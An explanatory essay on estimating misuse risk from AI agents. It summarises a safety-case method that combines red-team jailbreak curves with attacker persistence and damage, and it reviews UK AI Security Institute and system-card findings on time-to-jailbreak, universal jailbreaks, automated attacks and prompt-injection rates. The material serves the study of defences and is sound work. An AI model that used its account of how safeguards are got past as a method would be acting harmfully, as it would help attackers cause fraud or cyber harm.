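These tests alone can't show whether an agent is safe enough to release, because that also depends on how many people will try to misuse it, how long they will persist and how much harm they could do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) shows how an imaginary developer could combine these factors with test results in a *safety case*, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

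The developer asks experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team then tries to get the AI to fulfil them. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the AI would give without safeguards. For each red team member, the developer draws a curve showing how many requests that person has got the AI to fulfil after a given number of hours.

Testers should be at least as capable as the attackers they represent, with the same access to public jailbreaks and a budget for buying others. Clymer and colleagues recommend paying testers for success and excluding anyone who owns shares in the developer, because shareholders could profit from a weak test.

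During the main test, the developer doesn't ban the testers' accounts, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks. It tells them when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account.

The developer next estimates four things about potential misusers:

- *a*, the number of serious attempts per year
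- *D*, the average damage from a successful attempt
- *f(t)*, the distribution of effort, meaning how likely people are to spend each amount of time *t* before they stop
- *p(t)*, the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*

The expected damage per year is the number of attempts times the damage per success times the average chance of success. An integral finds this average by weighting the chance at each amount of effort by the share of people who make that effort. Without the AI, the risk is:

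R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

With the AI and its safeguards, it is:

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The added risk is R_post − R_none. (The paper prints the probability for an AI without safeguards in the first formula, but its own definitions require p_none.)

The red team's curves come in when the developer calculates p_post. Suppose someone could make *Q* useful requests a day to an AI without safeguards. Making *r* requests would take r/Q days. If the safeguards add E(r) days of looking for jailbreaks, then:

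p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is the chance of success with an AI that has no safeguards. The equation means that a person who spends 90 of 180 days getting past safeguards is as likely to succeed as someone who spends 90 days with an AI that has none.

In a hypothetical example, 50 people a year make a serious attempt. Of these, 80% give up after 30 days and 20% continue for 180 days. All of them spend half their time getting past the safeguards.

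| | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 180 days | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1% | 1% | 0.14 |
| AI without safeguards | 1% | 5% | 0.90 |
| AI with safeguards | 0.4% | 3% | 0.46 |

If each success causes $10 million of damage, the AI without safeguards adds $7.6 million of expected damage a year, and the safeguards reduce this to $3.2 million. The 20% of people who persist for 180 days account for about 63% of the remaining damage, up from 53% without safeguards. A developer who misjudged how many people are that persistent would therefore badly misestimate the total.

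### What if a universal jailbreak appears after release?

The red team's curves apply only until somebody finds a better attack. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue after release. If the estimated risk is heading above its limit, they want the developer to correct the problem within a month. The developer can strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the AI.

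One simulation tests whether responding within a month is fast enough. It models many attempts that start at different times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. People partway through an attempt keep their progress and then advance as fast as they would with an AI that has no safeguards. In the example, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, so a developer who responds within one month acts in time.

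The three-month figure is based on the assumption that a serious attempt is slow. Clymer and colleagues warn that even a month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days. A month would clearly be too long for the email assistant, since a misuser can produce scam letters within minutes of finding a jailbreak.

The month also has to include the time the developer takes to notice a jailbreak. In the earlier example, a criminal group used a private jailbreak for 140 days before the company found out. Under the simulation's assumptions, the risk would have passed the limit about 50 days before the company began to respond.

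A developer also can't count on fixing a weakness within a month. Anthropic finished the new classifier that Poireault describes in less than three weeks, but Fable 5 was withdrawn during that time. Microsoft still had no complete fix for the self-copying Word instructions after 144 days. The developer's plan therefore has to include switching off the affected feature.

### Are misusers independent novices?

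Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent, which is doubtful when people share jailbreaks. The formula for expected damage doesn't strictly need this assumption, because the average is the same whether successes come separately or together. But sharing still makes the estimate less accurate, because someone who copies a jailbreak spends almost no time getting past the safeguards.

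If there is a 10% chance that somebody publishes a universal jailbreak at the start of the year and the developer never blocks it, the expected number of successes in the invented example rises only from 0.46 to 0.50. But in a year when the jailbreak appears, the expected number is 0.90, almost twice the original estimate. The simulation is a better guide to such a year than the average.

The simulation assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try, which seems optimistic given how quickly users of criminal forums began discussing ways around Fable 5. If the number of attempts doubled after publication, the expected number of successes would double again, to 1.80.

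The other doubtful assumption is that the AI adds risk only by helping *novices*. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. This definition fits the more determined members of a crowd, but not a state group that employs experts and can work for years. If the AI would also help such a group, the developer needs a second estimate, with different figures for effort and damage and a red team that can match the group's skill.

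Automation weakens the assumption even for novices. At a hypothetical ten cents per automated attempt, $30,000 pays for 300,000 attempts, which a program can make unattended. Hours of human work are then a poor measure of persistence. A red team should record its spending on computing as well as its hours, and test what a novice could achieve with the whole budget.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They think a developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic values, although too much pessimism would make every system look dangerous. The method is still useful because the developer has to state how persistent it expects attackers to be, which it could leave out if it only claimed that its safeguards were strong.

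Their paper deals only with misuse, but a similar calculation would work for hijacking with the number of tries in place of time:

expected loss = attackers × average loss × Σ f(k) × S(k)

f(k) is the share of attackers who make k tries, and S(k) is the chance of succeeding within k tries on the tasks those attackers care about. For people who make only a few tries, S(k) is roughly k times the average success rate, so the formula gives nearly the same answer as the simple calculation for a crowd. For a group that makes 1,000 tries, the developer has to measure S(1,000) or estimate it from a shorter test. The two versions of the email assistant show that such an estimate can be badly wrong.

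### What the UK AI Security Institute measures

The UK AI Security Institute has published some of the best evidence on how long skilled people need to jailbreak a model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), by the head of the Institute's red team, reports that the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months for some models. At $100 an hour, the cost of an expert's time would rise from about $17 to $700, which would discourage many hobbyists but is a small expense for a criminal business.

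Davies is describing universal jailbreaks, and his team had broken every system it tested. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives a 40-fold difference, but only for certain kinds of malicious request. In one comparison, it took five hours to unlock misuse for biological weapons and ten minutes to unlock other harmful content. A developer who publishes only the five-hour figure may therefore mislead readers about how well the model resists fraud.

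More capable models were not necessarily harder to jailbreak. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, and Davies attributes the improvement in resistance to deliberate engineering. Testers therefore can't infer a new model's safety from its scores on other benchmarks.

In 2026 the Institute's experts still found some jailbreaks within hours, as with GPT-5.6. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team got hacking advice from OpenAI's then-newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute found one jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-turn agent tasks.

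An expert can make many attempts in an hour by automating them. The Star describes a demonstration in which the team got past another system's refusals with a program that sent it thousands of questions. A company that equated the experts' six hours with six hours of typing by a hobbyist would greatly underestimate what the experts had done.

### What system cards report

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses an average of 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks. This figure is useful for assessing a crowd that tries known methods. If an attacker had ten independent jailbreaks of the kind tested, the chance that at least one worked would be 59% for Astra and more than 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which refused 59% of requests. Neither refusal rate measures how long an expert would need to find a new jailbreak.

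Different measures of the same model can also move in opposite directions. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports the company's best result so far on an external test of prompt injection, a form of hijacking. But on misuse, Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. A combined safety score would have hidden this decline.

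Anthropic also found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, the public version, which has stricter safeguards. That is reassuring only to the extent that the people looking for one had skill and time. The finding doesn't cover Mythos 5.1, which is available to vetted customers with fewer restrictions.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 is more informative about persistence. According to VentureBeat, it separates the results by the agent's setting, the number of attempts and whether extra safeguards were on. Readers need that breakdown to see the gap between the model's results in coding and on a graphical interface.

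Readers can infer much less from a single percentage, even when the test was thorough. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, reports a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on the model as a coding agent, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. As with the two versions of the email assistant, the risk from a persistent adversary depends on whether the successes are spread evenly or come from a few weak scenarios. Publishing the number of successes in each scenario would show which is the case.
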